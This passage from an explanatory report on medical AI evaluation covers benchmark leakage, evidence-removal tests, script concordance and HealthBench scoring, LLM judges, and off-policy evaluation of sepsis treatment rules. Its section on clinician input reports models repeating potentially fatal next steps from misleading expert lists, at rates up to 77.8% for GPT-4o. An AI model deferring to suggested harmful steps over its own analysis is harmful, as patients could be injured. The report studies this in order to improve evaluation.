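Hindsight may not explain the whole gap. A good doctor would have asked the woman about her stools when she arrived, and she might well have mentioned them herself. MIMIC-IV contains no emergency doctor's note from that moment, so nobody can tell which details came up at the bedside and which someone selected later. Hindsight therefore accounts for at most 14.2 points, and possibly very little of that. Only notes written before the diagnosis was clear could show how much.

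The same gap in the data affects Microsoft's emergency result. If those cases came from MIMIC-IV, any account of how the illness began must come from later notes, which may have made the cases easier for both MAI-DxO and the doctors. A different *Science* study followed care more closely as it happened. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases at three points between triage and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or close in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The study had only 76 patients, so the difference amounts to about nine of them.

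Clues in benchmark texts seem to distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves. Zhu and colleagues let six agents order tests and receive the real results. On average, the agents were right 37.9% of the time when they started from the summary and 30.7% when they started from the arrival version. The summary's extra clues raised every agent's score, by 4.9 to 8.6 points, and the ranking changed only in that two neighbouring agents swapped places. Errors in an answer key made of recorded actions, by contrast, do not help every agent.

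A benchmark built on such texts can therefore overstate how well an agent would diagnose real patients and still show which of two agents is better. But the six agents differed widely in size and ability, so this result may not hold for agents that are more alike. Zhu and colleagues didn't test doctors, so it is unclear whether retrospective text helps doctors as much as it helps models.

### Taking the evidence away

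An agent may get the answer from the case text alone, so researchers need to check whether it uses the test results at all. Bao and colleagues checked this for Decision2Care, the agent that chooses from lists of named options, by removing one kind of evidence at a time and asking for the diagnosis again. In 37 patients with pancreatitis, removing two enzyme tests, lipase and amylase, cut accuracy by 54.1 percentage points. Removing anything else made no difference. Guidelines base the diagnosis on these enzymes, so the agent was relying on the right evidence.

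They also replaced the decisive results with normal ones. Accuracy across all 12 diseases fell from 86.5% to 22.2%, and the share of cases in which the agent was confident enough to act without a clinician's review fell from about half to 4.2%. Both drops are good signs, because a normal result should make a doctor doubt the diagnosis. If the agent had kept giving the recorded answer, it would have been relying on something other than those results.

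Bao and colleagues excluded patients whose history disclosed the diagnosis, but the remaining histories still contained much of the information needed to make it. Decision2Care had the correct diagnosis in 59.3% of cases before ordering any test.

Test results can also contain clinicians' conclusions. Decision2Care reads the radiologist's report rather than the scan. Each of its four confident mistakes followed a single imaging report, and in three cases it gave the right diagnosis after Bao and colleagues removed that report. Removing evidence shows what an agent depends on, but an agent that depends on a scan report may only be repeating what the radiologist wrote.

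### Right answers without the scans

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tests models on 191 teaching cases about the brain, head and spine, giving them the images themselves without a radiologist's help. The model sees a short history, requests one scan at a time and updates a list of four possible diagnoses after each scan. At least two physicians decided beforehand which scans were essential in each case.

A representative group of models averaged 0.39 out of 1 for the final diagnosis. Without images they still averaged 0.26, two-thirds of their score with images. Adding experts' written findings to the images raised the average to 0.58. The models were much better at using a specialist's description of a scan than at reading the scan.

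The benchmark also counts how often a model both reached a sufficiently correct diagnosis and obtained every essential scan. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so in 30.9% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15.8%. In one case, GPT-5.4 Mini received full marks for diagnosing caudal regression syndrome, a rare malformation of the lower spine, without having seen the relevant MRI scans. Scoring only the answer gives this the same credit as a diagnosis that the evidence supports.

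The stricter score relies on the physicians' opinion of what is essential, so a model that reached the right diagnosis through a different but sufficient set of scans would fail. This part of the test again measures agreement with clinicians, although a panel's list of necessary evidence is a better guide than a record of what one hospital ordered. Gemini 3 Flash also marked the diagnoses, including its own, so an independent judge would make its lead more convincing.

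### Repeating what the doctor thinks

A doctor may tell an AI system what she suspects before asking for its opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this changes the answer. The study ran 61 New England Journal of Medicine cases through 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first received the case alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The instructions told it to do its own analysis.

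Seeing the expert's list made the models' answers much more similar to it. The share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 points on average. But the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve this much just by repeating it.

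Lopez and colleagues therefore also tried lists with the correct diagnosis removed. The models then included that diagnosis in their answers 5.4 points less often than when they saw the case alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for the strongest configurations.

These two averages show how an agent could score well on an ordinary test by echoing doctors' opinions. Suppose a benchmark leaves the doctors' suspicions in the notes, and these include the right diagnosis in 90% of cases. If the averages applied there, the agent would score about 0.9 × 20.4 − 0.1 × 5.4 ≈ 18 points higher than it would without the suspicions. Evaluators could detect this effect by running each case with a right opinion, a wrong opinion and no opinion. Chen and colleagues avoid it in ClinTraj by withholding the clinicians' assessments and plans.

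The misleading lists also contained next steps that physicians had rated for potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11.1%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut the average repetition rate for these steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. In the three models tested, saying that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good ones.

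## Tests marked by panels of physicians: script concordance and HealthBench

A biopsy can show what disease a patient had, but not how much a doctor should have suspected it the day before, or whether a reply to an anxious parent was clear enough. For such questions, test makers often use the opinions of a group of physicians as the answer key. Using a group reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and the range of opinions lets a test give credit for more than one reasonable answer. But a system can score well on such a test by predicting what physicians will say.

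### Credit by vote

Medical schools have used one test of this kind, the script concordance test, since Bernard Charlin of the University of Montreal introduced it in 2000. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or plan, and one new fact. For a diagnosis, the examinee rates how the fact changes its likelihood, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2018) gives the example of a 45-year-old woman who has lost five kilograms in two months. The possible diagnosis is bowel cancer, the new fact is that a rectal examination with a finger was normal, and the examinee rates how much more or less likely cancer now seems.

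A panel of experts, preferably 15 or more, answers the same questions. The credit for each answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose ten experts split as follows.

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 6/6 = 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |

If these ten experts sat their own test, they would average (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.77 on this question. An examinee who predicted the panel's most popular answer would score 1, higher than the experts' average, and doing this on every question is the surest way to a perfect score. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were right.

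The test's developers treat the score as more than a measure of agreement with the panel. According to *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008), people who use the test infer that high concordance corresponds to optimal use of information. That inference holds only if the panel itself uses the information well.

### Ten language models take the test

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues turned the test into a benchmark for language models, with 750 questions from ten collections in several countries and specialties. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. The results appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises them. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models, at 67.8%.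 The models matched or beat students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

Unexpectedly, GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored higher (63.9%) than three models trained to do so: o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%). The same reversal had appeared in an earlier version of the study with four models, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, where GPT-4o led with 63.6%. McCoy and colleagues found that the reasoning models chose −2 and +2 too often and failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing, which they took as a sign of overconfidence. These models are now old, so the comparison with doctors may no longer hold, but the way the test scores confident answers hasn't changed.

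### Scoring higher by avoiding strong answers

Medical educators had long argued about how script concordance tests treat strong answers. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, reanalysed an existing test and found that extreme answers earned less credit, on average, than those near the middle. Part of the reason is that when experts disagree, a middle answer can get stray votes from both sides, while +2 can get them only from below.

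An examinee can exploit this without knowing any more medicine. When the critics changed every −2 answer to −1 and every +2 to +1, the average score rose from 49.5% to 69.2%. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have scored 57.6%, more than most real examinees. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend this way of scoring.

Their data came from a single test with a panel of eight, and later work found that the problem was real but smaller. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018, *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*) applied the all-zero strategy to three tests with larger panels. It scored between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average examinee. But on the test where it did best, it scored 52.2%, slightly more than the 51.6% that medical students earned by answering honestly. The researchers saw no sign that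 real examinees used the strategy.

The usual remedy is to include more questions whose most popular answer is an extreme one. *The script concordance test for clinical reasoning* (See, Tan and Lim, 2014) found that avoiding extremes raised the scores of the ten lowest scorers by at least one standard deviation, and that this advantage disappeared in simulated tests where the most popular answer was extreme for half the questions. Wan and colleagues tried this remedy in real examinations at an Australian medical school. In 2012, before the change, avoiding extremes would have raised the weakest tenth of third-year students from 50.2% to 55.6%, although it would not have helped the weakest fourth-years. From 2013, with balanced exams, students averaged 57.4%, but would have scored 46.7% by avoiding extremes and 23.9% by answering 0 throughout.

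Lubarsky and colleagues considered another remedy, cutting questions for which the panel's most common answer is 0. On one test, they had to reduce such questions to less than 7% of the total before an examinee who answered 0 every time scored two standard deviations below the average. That would discard most of the questions that check whether someone can recognise an irrelevant fact. In *The script concordance test*, a commentary on their paper, Custers (2018) adds that students would soon learn that 0 is rarely the best answer and start avoiding it.

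A language model that answers +2 where most experts answer +1 may be overconfident, or it may only place the line between "more likely" and "much more likely" differently, since nobody has defined that line. Changing the models' extreme answers to moderate ones, as the educators did with students, would show how many points they lost this way. It wouldn't correct the error when a model treats an irrelevant fact as important, because +1 is still wrong if the panel's answer is 0. *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (Education News Canada, 2025) also reports this second failure, which is better evidence of weak reasoning than a tendency to give extreme answers.

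### Whether the panel is right

Custers makes the more basic objection that giving the most credit to the most popular answer is a mild form of the fallacy that whatever most people believe is true. The experts don't have to explain their answers, so an examinee who sides with the minority never learns what, if anything, was wrong with that view. If five experts choose −1 and five choose +1, both answers earn full marks, although the new fact can't make the disease both less and more likely. Schools usually drop such questions. Wan and colleagues discard or rewrite 20 to 30% of theirs because the experts' answers are too scattered. This makes the key more consistent but removes some of the uncertainty the test is supposed to examine.

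For some questions, researchers can check the panel's answers against data. A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a finding occurs in people with a disease than in people without it. If the chance of a disease is 20%, the odds are 0.25. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 0.75, or a chance of 43%. A finding with a ratio of 1 leaves the chance unchanged, even if the experts believe otherwise. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* describes a study that compared emergency consultants' answers with published likelihood ratios. The results raised doubts about whether an expert panel is a valid standard for the test.

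Defenders point out that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4%, compared with 64.9% for 105 students. But doctors acquire both good judgement and the habits of their profession with practice, and either would raise their scores on a test that rewards agreement with other doctors. See and colleagues found little relation between script concordance scores and scores on a separate test of medical knowledge, though only 14 people took both.

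Some current users describe the score more modestly. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, a training study in which 13 geriatricians supplied the key, states that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion, not an outside standard. Hudon and colleagues have studied whether language models could replace the experts. If models supplied the key, a high score for another language model might show only that the models give similar answers.

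### HealthBench's written criteria

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians gave reasons as well as votes. They listed what a language model's reply to a health question or a longer conversation should and shouldn't contain. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item in this rubric carries positive or negative points and that a grader marks it as met or not met. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

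Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour. A rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for suggesting aspirin if he isn't allergic, and 3 for plain language, and subtract 8 for advising him to wait until tomorrow. A reply that tells him in plain language to call an ambulance but omits the aspirin would earn 13 of 18 points, or 72%. A reply could recommend a different treatment from the one his own doctor would have chosen and still get full marks if it met the criteria. This avoids the problem that ClinEnv's drug scores have with reasonable alternatives.

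The physicians write the criteria, but an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets them. To test the judge, the developers collected 60,896 grades from physicians, who assessed 29,511 replies against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. They compared GPT-4.1's grades with the physicians' using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, about as well as physicians did against each other, and the developers concluded that it had reached clinician-level agreement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the comparison on a sample and got 0.707.

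The check covers only the shared criteria. In the study of Google's summaries, which used HealthBench's rubrics, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were each specific to one conversation. These may be easier for GPT-4.1 to judge, because "recommends calling an ambulance" is more concrete than "contains no errors", but the published agreement figure doesn't show that they are.

### What 5,105 judgements can prove

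Kaul and Khurshid examined the criterion in this data for which truth matters most: that a reply contains no factual errors. Two clinicians and GPT-4.1 each judged whether each of 5,105 replies met it.

| | Both clinicians yes | Clinicians disagree | Both clinicians no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 yes (accurate) | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 no (inaccurate) | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The claim that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other holds here. The two clinicians gave the same answer in 3,847 cases, or 75%, and GPT-4.1 matched a given clinician's answer 79% of the time. A program that always answered "yes" would also have matched 79%, because clinicians usually considered the replies accurate. On macro-F1, however, that program would score about 0.44, while GPT-4.1 scores about 0.62 on these cases and the clinicians, compared with each other, score about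 0.63.

These results don't show how often GPT-4.1 was right. All three agreed in 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. If those shared answers are correct and GPT-4.1 is wrong in every other case, its accuracy is 66.2% and the clinicians' is about 88%. If GPT-4.1 is right in every case, its accuracy is 100% and the clinicians' is 78.5%. The table is consistent with both scenarios and with everything in between.

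Even the lower figure holds only if all three are right whenever they agree. If GPT-4.1 repeats some medical myths that clinicians believe, the judge could be right less than 66.2% of the time, and measuring agreement would not reveal it.

When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them is wrong. The clinicians disagreed in 1,258 cases, so at least 1,258 of their 10,210 answers, or 12%, were mistaken. With an error rate of that size, the bound from the thousand-decision example shows that a judge's agreement with clinicians could differ greatly from its accuracy.

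The table also shows that GPT-4.1 was a lenient judge. It passed 246 of the 451 replies that both clinicians called inaccurate, and rejected only 6.5% of the replies that both accepted. If two clinicians who independently see an error are usually right, the judge misses many of the errors that this criterion is supposed to catch. ClinTraj's judge instead raised too many false alarms, so an LLM judge's bias has to be measured separately for each task.

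### How often physicians disagree

The clinicians agreed on accuracy in 75% of cases, but two people who each answered "yes" 79% of the time at random would agree in 67%. The clinicians' agreement beyond chance is therefore only about 0.26, close to the 0.23 that ClinTraj's annotators reached on potential harm.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because one clinician noticed an error, such as a wrong dose, that the other missed. Looking up the dose would settle that disagreement better than a third opinion. The HealthBench data contain few third opinions, since 91.2% of the physicians' grades are for replies that exactly two of them graded.

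Graders can agree much better when the task is well defined. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial in which 92 physicians planned treatment with or without a language model, three graders gave the same marks to 328 of 400 answers (82%). Their agreement beyond chance was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.58 on one case to 0.90 on another. The trial's five cases are too few to show why one was so much harder to mark, but a single agreement figure for a whole benchmark can hide questions with far less reliable marks.

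### Errors that no criterion mentions

A rubric can also fail even when every grader applies it correctly. In the chest pain example, a reply that met all three positive criteria would score 100% even if it added that ibuprofen was safe to take for the pain. That advice is wrong in a suspected heart attack, but the physicians didn't think to list it as a mistake.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into replies that OpenAI's o3 had written to HealthBench questions, then having three strong models from different developers mark the versions with and without the errors. For each model, the most common result was a tie between the two versions. The three models agreed on which version was better, or on a tie, for only 37.7% of the pairs. HealthBench marking can therefore miss a new error, and when it does detect one, the result may depend on which model is marking.

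The judge can also affect rankings. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical questions, compared a judge that its developers had trained to follow physicians' marking with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models tested, but it was not equally strict with each of them. Only two of its top three models were also in the other judge's top three.

Rubrics that only add points can also favor long lists over well-chosen answers. A paper in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues reported that an AI model scored 89% on decisions about patient management, compared with 34% for physicians. A critic objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (allenlimd) that the rubric adds up 22 items and subtracts nothing for needless or wrong tests. A model that lists everything collects most of the points, while a doctor who names only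 the two tests that matter does not, though the doctor may have reasoned just as well. HealthBench is better protected because about 30% of the criteria applied to Google's summaries describe content to avoid, but the physicians have to foresee what a bad reply might contain.

### What physicians write and what they do

Physicians writing a rubric might draw on their bedside experience or write down what the guidelines recommend. To find out which, Kaul and Khurshid examined the 1,135 rubric criteria in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench based on 525 conversations started by medical professionals. They could trace around 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions directly to a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document.

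In practice, care follows guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time, by the estimates given earlier. The two figures can't simply be subtracted, because one is a share of written criteria and the other a share of occasions of care. A criterion such as "checks kidney function before prescribing" might come from a guideline and also describe what nearly every doctor does. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that physicians tend to write the official standard into a rubric and often depart from it when treating patients.

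Whether the rubric or recorded care is the better answer key depends on why doctors depart from guidelines. Some departures come from outdated training or lack of knowledge, and the rubric corrects these errors where copying recorded care would repeat them. Others may reflect knowledge of the patient. Kaul and Khurshid cite a 2022 study that found physicians may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives. Presumably they care at least as much about relatives as about other patients, and know more about them. The study doesn't show that the relatives fared better, so it can't prove that the departures were wise.

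A system can score well on such a rubric by reproducing guidelines, which means imitating what clinicians' professional bodies have written rather than what clinicians do. The guidelines often give good advice, but the rubric is a poor test of whether the system can recognise a patient to whom that advice doesn't apply.

### When the guideline misses the patient

The 87-year-old woman whose swollen feet were a side effect of diltiazem was such a patient. OpenEvidence's guideline-based plan proposed raising her furosemide and adding two more kinds of heart drug, although she already had trouble taking her prescribed drugs. Her doctor reduced the furosemide, added no drugs, and replaced a twice-daily tablet with a once-daily one. Kaul and Khurshid also gave the case to two versions of ChatGPT made for health workers. Both took account of her difficulty with tablets, but neither detected the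 side effect or advised less furosemide.

An answer key built for this case from the heart failure guidelines might give points for each recommended drug and for treating the swelling with more furosemide. The plan that worked would earn none of those points. The guidelines suit the average patient with a weak heart, but the solution for this patient was to undo an earlier step. An agent that manages patients over weeks will often face this situation.

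Guidelines also go out of date. In a second case, from the Mayo Clinic, OpenEvidence relied on cholesterol guidelines from 2018 and overlooked more precise laboratory measurements that newer guidelines discuss. Kaul and Khurshid criticise its reasoning but not its final plan. They note that the law may encourage such reasoning, because following a guideline can help protect a doctor against a malpractice claim, even though departing from one isn't malpractice in itself. Advice that stays close to guidelines can therefore be easy to defend but still wrong for the patient.

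### A drug label as the answer key

Drug labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration make a worse answer key, because they limit what a manufacturer may claim in its marketing and don't discuss off-label use. Off-label use, meaning prescriptions for purposes the regulator hasn't approved, makes up 30 to 80% of all drug use in some fields. Two benchmarks of treatment questions, RxQA and TreatmentPC, nevertheless rely mainly on labels to generate questions and check the answers.

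Kaul and Khurshid tested RxQA's automatic checks with a published case. A 28-year-old woman had been in hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, and her doctors found none of the usual causes. She carried one unusual copy of CFTR, the gene involved in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that acts on the protein this gene produces, and her pancreatitis resolved. The test question was whether the drug would be harmful, effective with high certainty, effective with low certainty, or ineffective.

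The best answer is "effective, with low certainty", since some evidence already linked unexplained pancreatitis to this gene. But the label doesn't mention her gene variant or her condition. When the researchers gave Google's Gemini the label and asked it to check the answer "ineffective", it approved that answer and rejected the others, treating the lack of any mention of a use as a statement that the drug didn't work for it. Newer versions of Gemini made the same mistake.

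One recovery can't prove that the drug caused it, and the researchers accept that the science is uncertain. They also showed that the model's reasoning wasn't at fault. Gemini chose the right answer when it was given the case report. When it was given the same report and an invented patient with a normal gene and pancreatitis from heavy drinking, it correctly said that ivacaftor wouldn't help. Pharmacists review RxQA's questions after the automatic checks and might catch such an error, but TreatmentPC has no such review.

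If the answer key were wrong here, an agent would lose points for knowing more than the label contains. The key would still look authoritative, because every answer could be traced to an official document.

### Where physicians are the right judges

Kaul and Khurshid want to keep physicians in evaluation, and they accept that people are the final judges of empathy, social norms and ethics. If experienced doctors find a reply to a grieving family cold, no laboratory result could show that it was warm. For such qualities, there is no better measurement than agreement among people. Patients, however, can judge better than physicians whether an explanation was easy to understand.

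Safety depends on both facts and values. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and one in 200 such babies has a dangerous infection. That rate is a fact, and records of many babies are a better guide to it than a panel's impression. Whether the risk justifies a night in the emergency department is a value judgement, which physicians are well placed to help make because they see both the missed infections and the needless visits. HealthBench has a shared criterion on emergency referral, and a reply's score on it combines the factual question with the value judgement.

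Evaluators can at least report such criteria separately. *Does the Citation Matter?* included an analysis that excluded the criteria about seeking or referring to care from both the points earned and the points available. Evaluators could do the same with the criteria for tone and clarity. A hospital could then see whether a model's high score came from sound medical claims or from how well the model communicated.

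Another reply is that tests should measure conformity, because any medical AI in use has to follow guidelines and professional consensus. A hospital has good reason to want this, because it must be able to explain an agent's advice to patients and regulators, and an agent that departs from accepted practice on a hunch is dangerous. Kaul and Khurshid answer that medical evidence is full of unresolved controversy, which AI should help to settle, and they want real treatment outcomes in the answer key. In the meantime, a conformity score can serve as a minimum requirement if evaluators review each departure individually. The doctor who stopped the diltiazem would fail under the guideline-only key imagined above, and only someone who read her reasons would know that she was right.

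## Sepsis treatment policies judged by patients' recorded outcomes

Hospital records show which patients survived, so researchers can try to score a treatment rule by survival instead of by agreement with doctors or guidelines. They have probably tried this most often for sepsis. Because nobody followed the rule, they have to estimate how the patients would have fared under it. The estimates can favour a rule that departs from normal practice, which a score based on agreement can never do, but they are most precise for rules close to normal practice.

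### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain and practice varies widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned doses by reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the series of actions with the best final result rather than the one doctors would typically choose.

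The researchers took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and divided each into four-hour steps. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, based on 48 measurements and other facts about each patient. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. They scored survival for 90 days as 100 and death as −100. The software started with an arbitrary treatment rule, calculated the expected score from every state, switched each state to its best action, and repeated these calculations and switches until the rule stopped changing.

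Komorowski and colleagues tested the finished rule on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians, and concluded that its treatment was "on average reliably higher" in value. The rule would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while the clinicians gave them 17% of the time.

The size of the gain is a reason for caution. A score of 84.5 implies that about 8% of patients would die, since 92 survivors and 8 deaths average 84 points. The implied share could be lower still, because the score counts later rewards slightly less. The actual share who died in hospital was 16.4%. Changing the doses of two familiar treatments would therefore have cut deaths by roughly half or more, in a disease for which, according to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed.

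### Lower mortality when doctors agreed with the model

The paper's second argument was that mortality was lowest among patients who received the doses the AI Clinician suggested. Mortality rose as actual doses moved further above or below the suggested ones.

Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched a model's recommendations doesn't prove the model right, because doctors choose doses according to how ill a patient is. The sickest patients receive the most vasopressor and die most often, even if every dose is correct. A rule that always recommends a low dose will match the care of mildly ill patients, most of whom survive, and differ from the care of patients close to death.

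Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, demonstrated the problem on sepsis records from MIMIC-III in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They plotted mortality against the gap between the actual dose and the dose a learned rule recommended, and found the expected U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched. They then drew the same plot for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced a similar U, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

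This was partly because of how the researchers had grouped the doses. Most doses were tiny compared with the largest ones, so all but the top level looked almost like no treatment on the plot. Researchers still used the argument. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) took lower mortality at smaller dose gaps as a sign that following the model could improve survival.

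### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation tries to make a fairer comparison. Its most common form, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new rule would have been likely to choose. Let *H* be a patient's whole history of states and actions and *R*(*H*) the outcome. The value of the new rule, π_new, is the average outcome over the histories it would produce:

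V = Σ P_new(*H*) *R*(*H*).

The records contain histories produced by the clinicians' rule, π_clin. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of each history under that rule gives

V = Σ P_clin(*H*) × [P_new(*H*) ÷ P_clin(*H*)] × *R*(*H*),

which is an average over the recorded patients, each weighted by the ratio in square brackets.

The probability of a history is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the chosen action and the probability of the patient's response to it. If a patient responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it, the starting state and the responses cancel out of the ratio. Only the choices remain:

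*w*(*H*) = Π over steps *t* of π_new(*a*_t | *s*_t) ÷ π_clin(*a*_t | *s*_t),

where *a*_t is the recorded action and *s*_t the patient's state at that step. The estimate is the sum of *w* × *R* over all patients, divided by the number of patients.

In a simple example, clinicians gave a drug to 80 of 100 similar patients, and 60 of those 80 survived. Of the 20 who did not get the drug, 10 survived. A new rule would treat half of the 100 patients. To estimate survival under that rule, each treated patient gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and each untreated patient gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The estimated survival rate is (60 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5) ÷ 100 = 62.5%. Treating half of the patients would achieve this rate if the treated and untreated groups were equally ill.

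### How many patients remain

Each patient's weight is the product of the weights for their individual treatment decisions. If the new rule recommends only one action in each state, it gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single decision where the clinician chose differently removes the patient from the estimate. If a rule agrees with clinicians 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability that it agrees throughout a 20-step stay is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, which leaves about 115 of 10,000 stays.

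| Agreement at each step | Stays that match for all 20 steps, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8,179 |
| 95% | 3,585 |
| 90% | 1,216 |
| 80% | 115 |
| 60% | 0.4 |

In the thousand-decision example, the copier agreed with clinicians 95% of the time and the better decider 85.5%. Over 20 steps, 3,585 stays would remain for evaluating the copier and about 436 for the better decider. The better decider would have about an eighth as much evidence, only because it disagreed with clinicians more often.

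The patients who remain may also have unequal weights. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*², estimates how many equally weighted patients would provide the same information. If one patient has a weight of 99 and 99 others have a weight of 1 each, the effective sample size is about four.

Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned rule, also with 750 states, on 3,855 patients and found that on average only 25 had non-zero weights. If five of 25 patients die, the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%. The patients with non-zero weights also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 in the full data. Even for a rule that always chose the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients had non-zero weights.

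The AI Clinician's developers gave every stay a nonzero weight by assuming that the rule took its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, one mismatch still makes a stay's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal.

Other methods reduce the noise but can introduce other errors. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps estimates within the range of real outcomes but introduces bias. Doubly robust methods fill gaps with a model's predictions, which may be too optimistic. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, the model alone scored the learned rule so highly that, to match the score, every patient would have had to survive and leave intensive care in less than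 half the usual time. Under one doubly robust method, the rule appeared better than clinicians. Under a method that didn't use the model, that advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone scored best.

Developers who want reliable estimates therefore have a reason to keep their treatment rules close to current practice. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this, along with rules that offer several acceptable actions instead of one. They hope to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". This is sensible advice for avoiding harm, but a rule that improves on practice by departing from it at many steps can hardly be tested on recorded outcomes.

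### What the doctor saw and nobody recorded

The weights correct only for differences between patients that appear in the recorded state. Anything else that influenced both the treatment and the outcome is a hidden confounder.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients look identical in the record, but half have blotchy skin, a sign of poor circulation that nobody wrote down. Doctors give a vasopressor only to those 50. The drug cuts their risk of death from 50% to 40% and would not change the risk for the rest, which is 10%. The record therefore shows 20 deaths among the 50 treated patients and 5 among the 50 untreated. Importance sampling uses these figures to evaluate three rules.

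| Rule for these 100 patients | Estimated deaths | True deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Never give the drug | 10 | 30 |
| Give it to half, at random | 25 | 27.5 |
| Always give it | 40 | 25 |

The estimates put the rules in exactly the wrong order. Adding more patients like these would not help, because the percentages would stay the same. The middle rule is also the best possible copy of the doctors for a system with no information about the patient's skin. All its weights are 1, so its estimate equals the doctors' actual result of 25 deaths, even though the doctors could pick out the patients who needed the drug and the rule can't.

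A lack of data can similarly distort the learning itself. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the software rated the rarely tried option above the one with known bad results. The records can't show whether a confounder is missing, so clinicians have to judge that.

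### The dispute over the AI Clinician

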